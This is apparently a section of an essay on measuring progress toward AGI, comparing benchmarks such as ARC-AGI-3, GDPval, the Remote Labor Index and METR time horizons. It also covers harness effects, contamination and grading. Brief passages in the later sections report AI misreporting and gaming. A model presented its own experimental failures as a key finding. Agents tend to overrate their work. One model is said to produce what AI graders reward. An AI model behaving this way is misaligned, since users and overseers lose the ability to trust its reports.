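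A total score can also hide a complete failure in one ability. A system that gets full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory storage totals 90%, the same as a system that gets 9 out of 10 on all ten. The first system would excel at every task that needs no new knowledge but would forget an employer's procedures by the next morning, while the second could learn them in its first week and apply them the following week.

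Combining the ten scores with a geometric mean instead (multiplying them together and taking the tenth root) gives GPT-5 a zero, because one of its scores is zero. If its memory storage score rose from 0 to 1 out of 10, the sum would rise from 57% to 58%, but the geometric mean would rise from zero to 49%, which is surely too much for a slight improvement. An employer can't learn from either formula how much the missing ability would matter in a given job. That depends on how often the job requires the ability and whether something else can replace it. For example, an AI company can make up for missing memory storage by having its model write notes to a file and read them the next day.

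### Google DeepMind's profile

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, also base their framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) on psychology, but they do not add up the scores. They criticize earlier efforts for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people.

Burnell and colleagues list ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each use several of the basic faculties together. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they recommend measuring it throughout.

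An evaluator would first test an AI system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private so that developers can't train on them, and someone independent should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. The evaluator would then calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty. The resulting profile might show that a system outperforms 99% of people in reasoning but only 20% in learning.

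They single out two strong profiles. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real-world settings. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample at anything tested. They prefer the 99th percentile to the best score in the sample because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Even so, in a sample of 1,000 people, the 99th percentile depends on about ten of them.

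Being above the median in all ten faculties is a strict standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Abilities are correlated in people, so the real share is larger, but it is still well below half. However, the sample is not limited to specialists, so a system at the 99th percentile may still be worse than a practising professional. The profile suits a capability threshold that compares AI with the general adult population, and Burnell and colleagues say that it cannot replace tests of the actual work a system will do.

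The framework has no results so far, since the published profiles are of hypothetical systems. Good tests are scarcest for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. A theoretical worry about both this framework and that of Hendrycks and colleagues is that their lists describe how abilities divide up in people, which may not fit machines. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human faculties may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines may have others that people lack.

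### ARC-AGI

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, since a high score on a familiar task may only reflect practice. Each of his ARC-AGI puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second, released in March 2025.

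Models that answered immediately did badly on the first version of ARC-AGI, however much text they had trained on. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made rapid progress from 2024. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Ten models released between June and November 2026 all scored 98.5% on the first version. Two of them, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6, scored 89.2% and 95.0% on the second version, and 35% and 99.95% on the third. Test conditions may explain some of the gap on the third version, but the first version's scores alone gave no sign of any difference between the two models.

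The other problem was *contamination*, which happens when a model trains on a test's questions or on close copies of them. ARC-AGI's puzzles for official scoring are private, but developers can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with the first two versions, whether deliberately or not. As evidence, it cites a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour names for the numbers in a puzzle, although the model had been given only grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or of which colour each number stood for.

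A model can also score fairly well without general intelligence. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a model trained from scratch that scored 35.69% on a public leaderboard for the second version with only 76 million parameters, vastly fewer than the leading general models have.

#### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with 135 small video games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then apply this to later, harder levels. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and aimed to reject levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts.

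The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI uses *a*, the level score is

S = (h/a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that uses twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels, an AI that finishes only the first three can get at most 6/15, or 40%.

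Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's frequent statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that everyone can solve every game. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among only the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed it, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a stricter baseline at launch, set by the second-best of the ten players.

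A forum commenter, momom2, objected that this method guarantees a high human score and amounts to "p-hacking", the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The criticism is fair when applied to the headline human score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's own game records that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the way the baseline is calculated would put the average tester below 100% anyway. However, no adjustment to the human baseline would have changed the conclusion at launch, because every leading model scored below 1%.

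#### One model, two scores

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 soon reached 30.2%. OpenAI investigated its model's low score and found that ARC Prize's harness caused much of the problem. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game and its plan again from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

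OpenAI then ran the model with two settings from its own products. One kept the reasoning, and the other, called *compaction*, summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

Chollet accepted part of the complaint. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that general settings any customer can use are fair, but harnesses built for this benchmark are not. An earlier experiment shows the problem with such harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness contained the researchers' own insight into certain games, which didn't carry over to the other game.

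ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for all companies and passes on only the notes that a model writes for itself. The "provider adapter" uses the memory features of the model's developer. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives results for both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

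| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% takes the best result from each column. At every setting, the model was almost perfect when it could keep its reasoning, so it could work out the games. The standard harness mostly measured how well it could pass its understanding on to itself in notes. The model did better with no private reasoning than with a little, perhaps because without it, the model does more of its thinking in its replies, which the standard harness keeps.

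Which of the two numbers to use depends on what is being compared. The adapter result is more relevant for comparing AI with people at work, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago and employers will use AI with its memory features on. Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, although they concede that this is a little like calling people more intelligent when they have a calculator. Using a shared harness to compare models removes one source of difference, but it may handicap some models more than others.

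The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. Among the scores in ARC Prize's results table are 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. With the standard harness, Faisal reports 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. An ARC-AGI-3 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the harness, which can change it by about 30 points.

With the provider adapter at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, but found that once a leading model understands a game, it uses about as many actions as a person or fewer. However, the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while each human tester was paid less than $18 a game, including the bonus for finishing it.

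ARC Prize does not treat the result as proof of AGI, and said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not be proof. Unlike most jobs, the games have fixed rules and a definite end. Nobody outside the companies can rule out that developers trained their models on invented games of the same type, although the private games use largely different mechanics from the public ones. The next version, which ARC Prize plans to release in early 2027, is meant to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

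### Very hard questions and very easy ones

*Humanity's Last Exam*, by Phan and colleagues (2025) at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of about 2,500 questions at the edge of academic knowledge, in subjects from mathematics to classics. Specialists wrote the questions, and each has one short answer that a grader can check. The organisers rejected questions that leading models could already answer, which partly explains why the best model in the original paper scored only 8%.

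In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Two months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had scored 57.2%, according to AGI Society's comparison. Both models used tools such as web search, which the models in the 2025 paper did not have, so the rise from 8% to 74.2% reflects access to tools as well as better models. Because most of the questions are public, contamination is possible both in training and during the test, when a search could find a page that discusses the question.

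Some of the official answers are also wrong, so a model can lose marks for answering correctly. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published evidence. The exam's makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5's score on this set at 68%.

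The exam has no human baseline in the usual sense, because nobody has sat all of it. Whoever wrote a question can presumably answer it, so full marks would match the pool of contributors, with the best person answering each question. Any one contributor would probably fail most questions outside their own field. An AI scoring 74.2% would far outscore any individual but still fall short of the pool. Even this comparison doesn't show how the specialists would do on questions that were new to them, because they wrote their own questions at leisure and already knew the answers.

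Kelly and colleagues at Google took the opposite approach in *Humanity's First Exam* (24 November 2026). Its 544 questions are easy for people, and they were built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of the same question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

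Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide how badly it can fail. A small error rate matters when a job has many steps. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, it will complete a 20-step job only 54% of the time. This estimate is too pessimistic for programming, because agents can often notice and correct mistakes by testing the code. It is more accurate for tasks such as reading figures from a chart, where later steps may not reveal a mistake.

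Together, the two exams show that AI capability is jagged. The strongest models can answer most of a set of questions that almost everyone would get wrong, but they are not yet fully reliable on questions that almost anyone could answer.

### Combining benchmarks on one scale

When every benchmark saturates within a year or two, no single one can track progress for long. The research institute Epoch AI deals with this by merging many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model gives each AI system one ability number, and gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability:

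expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A system whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all the abilities and difficulties at once from systems' actual scores. Two systems can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other systems' scores link the tests. A system that scores 40% on a hard benchmark can rank above one that scores 95% on an easy one.

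Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, and Epoch found soon afterwards that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record of 169 since its release in September. The 5-point gain took a little over two months. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate the same gain would have taken more than four months.

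The index is useful for comparing AI systems and measuring the pace of progress, but it can't show that AI has overtaken people, because its points have no fixed meaning in human terms. A score of 174 isn't a percentage, and a 10-point gain doesn't correspond to a fixed multiple of capability. Putting people on the scale would require giving the same benchmarks to a defined group under the same conditions, and most of the benchmarks have only weak human baselines or none. The index also reduces each system to one number, so it can't show that a system reads charts badly but proves theorems well.

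### What the tests leave out about groups

All these tests compare AI with people who work alone, or with no people at all. A group can do much better than an individual, even if it only keeps its best member's result. For example, an ARC-AGI-3 game that only just qualified was solved by two of its ten testers. A tester picked at random has a 20% chance of being one who solved it, while a random group of five of those testers has a 78% chance of including at least one. If four of the ten solved it, the chances are 40% and 98%.

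Those figures leave out cooperation. Five people around one screen could share what they discovered about the controls and correct each other's wrong guesses, or they could waste moves arguing. Individual results, including those that Google DeepMind's profile would collect, can't show which effect would be stronger.

Testing groups on short tasks would be cheap. ARC Prize paid each tester $115 for a 90-minute session, so five people would have cost $575 plus bonuses, compared with the $19,000 it spent on one run of GPT-6 Astra. Testing groups on the projects that employers actually form teams for would be expensive. A baseline from ten engineers working on a design for three months would cost two and a half years of one engineer's salary and would include only one team.

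## Testing performance on paid work

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, suggested replacing the Turing test with an *employment test*, in which machines would have to do the jobs that people do for pay. He would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI, treats this as a harder test than having a robot enrol at a university and earn a degree. Nilsson's lecture slides list receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer as sample jobs, but also the physical jobs of housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a system that did every cognitive task perfectly but no physical work would fail part of the test.

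In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposed a test for work done through a computer. A judge designs several days of work for a subject, which is either an AI or a skilled professional. The subject has internet access, a browser and Zoom. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call centre operator, then have it take calls and give it feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. The judge doesn't reveal the work in advance, so developers can't tune a model to it. Ng thinks they do this, at least indirectly, with published tests. The AI also has to learn on the job during the training period, which most benchmarks don't require.

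Passing once would be evidence about only one job. If judges picked jobs at random, an AI that could do only half of all cognitive jobs would pass half the time. An AI would have to pass 29 tests in a row to show with 95% confidence that it could do at least 90% of cognitive jobs, since one that could do exactly 90% would have just under a 5% chance of doing so. Running 29 multi-day tests, each with a professional for comparison, would be slow and expensive. Researchers have mostly divided jobs into tasks that an AI can attempt in one session.

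### Single tasks against an expert

OpenAI released the GDPval benchmark in September 2025. *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations in nine of the sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and workers in those occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI chose the highest-earning occupations in each sector that are mostly digital. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task includes any files the worker needs and requires a product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. An expert needs seven hours on average, and the longest tasks take several weeks.

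To grade a task, another expert in the field compares two unlabelled products, one from the AI and one from a human expert, and picks the better one or declares a tie. OpenAI reports a *win rate*, and often a second figure that adds ties. If an AI wins 40 of 100 comparisons, ties 15 and loses 45, its win rate is 40% and its wins-plus-ties rate is 55%. A headline could use the second figure to say that the AI matches or beats experts most of the time, although it lost more often than it won. Two equally good professionals would win equally often against each other, so the clearest sign that an AI has overtaken the experts is that it wins more often than it loses.

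Claude Opus 4.1 was the strongest model in OpenAI's first study. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the expert's on about 47% to 48% of the tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives its win rate as 48% for PowerPoint files, 46% for PDFs and 45% for Excel files, but only 14% for plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. One possible reason is that Opus 4.1 was particularly good at making documents look attractive, which helps much less in plain text. If so, part of its win rate in the other formats reflects appearance, which matters less to an employer who mainly needs accurate figures.

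OpenAI now also uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, which has longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. This gain is hard to interpret without the starting score, because a rise from 47% to 53% could mean that AI had overtaken the experts, while a rise from 20% to 26% would leave it far behind them. GDPval v2 scores are not comparable with scores on GDPval-AA v2, which is a separate benchmark.

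### Whole projects against a freelancer

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of projects that freelancers completed for money. Scale AI chose freelance work because each project is self-contained, with a clear brief, a price and a finished product. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the RLI contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. The median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at least 25 hours and about $600, because a few projects are very large.

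In one project, a client wants to see their engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone instead of its emerald-cut one. The worker has to deliver a new 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a paying client would accept the AI's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

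When the index came out in October 2025, scores ranged from 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.5% for Manus, a commercial agent, according to Jones's *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that in mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects. Another figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, covers only 218 of the projects and would fall to 14.6% if the model had failed the other 22, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the newest model scored 41.3%, or 99 projects, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

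The best automation rate rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. Some of the early rise came from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety gave the mid-2026 models up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent to inspect the work as a demanding client would and send it back for revision. The center found this useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

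The reports don't include a rate for a second human freelancer, so it is unclear what score would count as human level. If another professional of equal skill did all 240 projects, evaluators would prefer the original work on some of them, so the second freelancer would score less than 100%. A system could therefore match freelancers overall with an automation rate well below 100%. Hiring freelancers to redo a few dozen projects, at a median price of $200, would give a rough answer for several thousand dollars.

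### The length of task that AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI's capability by its *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a stated probability. Task length is based on how long people take to do the work. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks as quickly as they can. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* adds that METR paid them extra for speed or success and gave them up to eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates.

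An agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks, usually six times. METR fits a curve that predicts success from task length:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the task's length for a human, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 10 hours and β is 0.6, the predicted success rate is 50% on a 10-hour task, 80% on a 2-hour task and 23% on a 40-hour task. The 80% time horizon in this example is a fifth of the 50% time horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

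A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could rely on it for them.

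The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that the task set has relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the data don't show where its curve would fall to 50%, so the horizon might be 20 hours or 200. The method therefore needs harder tasks to measure the strongest models of late 2026.

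An 8-hour task in METR's tests is one that would take a new hire or an outside contractor eight hours, because METR's testers start with no knowledge of the project. Someone who knew the code well might need much less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can score, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring, performance dropped substantially. For these reasons, METR rejects the idea, common in newspapers, that an 8-hour horizon means an AI can do a day's work. The same limits affect estimates that use METR's data to convert tokens into workers.

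Cognitive work in general may not have a time horizon. METR found that time horizons grew at similar exponential rates in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. On the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects took people longer. Models finished some long coding and digital art projects in minutes but could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional does quickly. The type of work mattered more than its length, so a time horizon should always be reported with the kind of task it describes.

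### The standard for an employee's work

Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do the work of its own staff. The trial had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models got about as much context as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

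Epoch graded the output with the same checklists, or *rubrics*, that it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% on a task would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or returned all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier items on the rubrics, so the score doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the work.

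Some of the errors would have done harm if nobody had caught them. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer at all. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Correcting that setting would take a minute, but a reader of the report would first have to suspect that the finding was false. On a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but crammed so much into a chart that it communicated nothing clearly.

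Epoch AI repeated the trial with newer models and published the results on 17 November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index. The result covers the work of one research organisation, and 11 tasks are too few to estimate a percentage for anything broader.

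The choice of tasks also makes the result understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task that AI learns to do, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails. A fairer measure of progress would keep those tasks in the total and weight each one by the staff time it used to take.

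### Why the scores differ so much

GDPval and the RLI came out about a month apart in 2025. The best model matched or beat experts on almost half of GDPval's tasks, while the best agent matched freelancers on 2.5% of the RLI's projects. Both results were credible, and the results of later tests differ almost as widely.

| Test | Work | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Single tasks from 44 occupations | An expert prefers the AI's product or calls a tie | 47–48% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) |
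| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | At least as good as the freelancer's work | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| METR time horizons | Software, machine learning and security tasks | Mostly an automatic check | Too high to measure reliably (2026) |
| Epoch's staff tasks | Research, data and design work | Every item that Epoch requires of an employee | None of six models (November 2026) |

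GDPval's tasks take seven hours on average and the median RLI project about 11.5, a difference too small to account for the gap between 47% on GDPval and 2.5% on RLI. The two sets also contain different kinds of work. Many GDPval tasks end in an office document, which models can produce by writing code or text, whereas many RLI projects require 3D modelling, video or audio, for which an agent has to operate professional software and judge the result by eye or ear.

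The amount of context in the instructions also matters. Each GDPval task gives the model everything it needs at the start, which the research firm SemiAnalysis criticized when it released a harder benchmark, GDPx, in November 2026. In one GDPx task, the model works on the purchase of a snack company and must find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed 12% of the work overall, and nearly every model scored zero on finance and law.

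Artificial Analysis found a similar pattern with AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks with information spread across chat messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from reading several sources together. Reviewers will find these omissions harder to spot because the finished work looks right.

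Results on AA-Briefcase also depend heavily on whether a task has to be completely right. Claude Fable 5 met the highest share of individual requirements, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. The scoring method also matters for Agents' Last Exam, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built to test the prediction that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs by 2027. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that agents completed about one task in four in July 2026. OpenAI later claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on this test, but the measure it used gives partial credit, so the result doesn't show which model finished more tasks.

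Incomplete work can still be useful. Researchers at Handshake AI and McGill University had investment bankers assess AI's attempts at a junior banker's tasks, each with about 150 requirements. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* reports that the bankers considered none of the outputs fit to send to a client. They judged that 13% needed light edits and 27% were unusable, but more than half of the bankers said they would still use the AI's work as a starting point. The models dated from early 2026 or earlier, but the distinction between useful and finished work also applies to newer ones. An AI that saves a banker three hours on every task has replaced some labour even if it never finishes a task alone.

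#### Winning the tasks and failing the project

Suppose an interior designer and an AI each produce many short pieces of work, such as floor plans and lists of materials. Graders score each piece out of 100, and clients accept anything above 70. The designer always scores 85. The AI scores 90 on 80% of the pieces and 40 on the other 20%. The AI wins 80% of blind comparisons between single pieces, the kind of comparison GDPval uses.

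A client then orders a renovation plan made up of eight such pieces, all of which have to be acceptable. The designer succeeds every time. If the AI's bad pieces occur at random, the chance that all eight are acceptable is

0.8⁸ = 0.17

so the AI fails 83% of the projects. The win rate hides this because it counts the AI's narrow wins, by 5 points, the same as its heavy losses, by 45. An employer who needs single pieces and can throw away the bad ones should prefer the AI, and one who needs whole plans without checking them should prefer the designer.

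Checking the work can raise the success rate. If a second agent catches half of the bad pieces and the AI repairs them, each piece is acceptable 90% of the time and the success rate for projects rises to 43%. The success rate also depends on how errors are distributed. If all the bad pieces fell in the same fifth of the projects, the AI would complete the other 80% without errors. The RLI results suggest that errors cluster, because success did not fall with the length of the project. For example, an AI that can't operate animation software will fail at both short and long animation projects.

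#### Who grades the work

Expert graders often disagree. On OpenAI's public subset of GDPval, human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, according to Under30CEO. This disagreement partly averages out over hundreds of tasks, but it makes a one- or two-point lead between models hard to trust.

Automatic graders are cheaper than human evaluators, but their scores can be consistently too high or too low. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the RLI and adjusted it until it gave older models about the same automation rate as people did, around 3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, while human evaluators gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so an AI judge can help compare models but can't establish how close they are to human level.

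One project shows why the judge was too generous. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around. AI judges do this badly for the same reason that AI workers do.

AI graders can do better with narrow questions about text and numbers. In the banking study, the AI grader agreed with human reviewers on 88.2% of individual requirements, slightly more often than two human reviewers agreed with each other. But developers may train models, deliberately or not, to satisfy such graders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that he thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which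 may not be what the user wanted. A claim that AI has passed a work test is therefore much stronger if people in the profession graded the newest model's output.

### How much cognitive work the tests cover

An ideal test would draw tasks at random from all the cognitive work people do, in proportion to the hours they spend on it. If *w(j)* is the share of working hours that goes to type of work *j*, and *p(j)* is the share of such tasks that AI does well enough, the overall share is

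the sum of w(j) × p(j) over all types of work j

Suppose an AI succeeds at 90% of coding tasks and 10% of design tasks. It would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of each, but in an economy with nine hours of design work for every hour of coding, the correct score is 18%. The choice of tasks can also change which AI scores highest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports an 8.7-point lead for Claude Fable 5.2 over Gemini 4 Carbon on a coding test, but Gemini leads by 2.5 points on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows.

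No existing test weights its tasks to match the whole world's cognitive work. GDPval comes closest to a systematic sample, since it uses US wage statistics and O\*NET, the US government's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. However, it takes the highest-earning digital occupations and gives each the same number of tasks, regardless of how many people work in it. Its results are also weak evidence about office work in India or Mozambique, which may involve different tasks. The RLI represents what clients buy from freelancers online, so it contains a lot of design and animation but little of the work done in an insurance office.

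Even O\*NET is too coarse for some purposes. A single entry can cover both routine and very difficult versions of the same activity, and AI may be able to do only the routine ones. New kinds of work also take time to appear in official lists. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a dedicated list of activities for tracking the automation of AI research. Similar lists for medicine, law or government would let researchers say which part of a job they had tested.

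A larger problem is that a test needs written instructions, a set of files and a product that someone can grade. Much cognitive work has none of these. An experienced office manager knows which supplier is always late and which customer will complain about a price rise, and may never have written it down. METR says that most real work depends on things its tasks leave out, including earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with existing code. An employer can give an AI some of this knowledge by recording meetings and messages, but only the parts that someone in the organisation has said or written.

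Work with other people is also hard to turn into a test. A manager who settles a dispute between two colleagues produces nothing a grader can compare with another manager's work, and the outcome depends on how the colleagues react. The management researcher Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers the model "almost" an AGI for intellectual tasks on a computer. He notes that this definition leaves out both interaction with other people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Ng's test would cover some of this work, since the judge could have the AI handle calls or attend meetings.

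When a benchmark covers only some kinds of cognitive work, the share of all cognitive work that AI can do remains uncertain. Suppose a benchmark represents 40% of the hours people spend on cognitive work, and AI succeeds at 80% of its tasks. AI can then do at least 32% of all cognitive work, if it fails at everything outside the benchmark, and at most 92%, if it succeeds at everything else. Adding more tasks of the same kind makes the 80% more precise, but narrowing the range requires testing the kinds of work the benchmark leaves out.

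Some of the missing work may disappear before anyone tests AI on it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of copying what people did. If AI agents at two companies can settle an invoice directly, nobody has to write the polite reminder, and an AI's skill at writing reminders no longer matters. A list of tasks drawn from today's jobs can show whether AI could replace people in their current work, but it is a less reliable guide to how much of that work employers will still need once they reorganise around AI.

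## Counting and pricing AI labour

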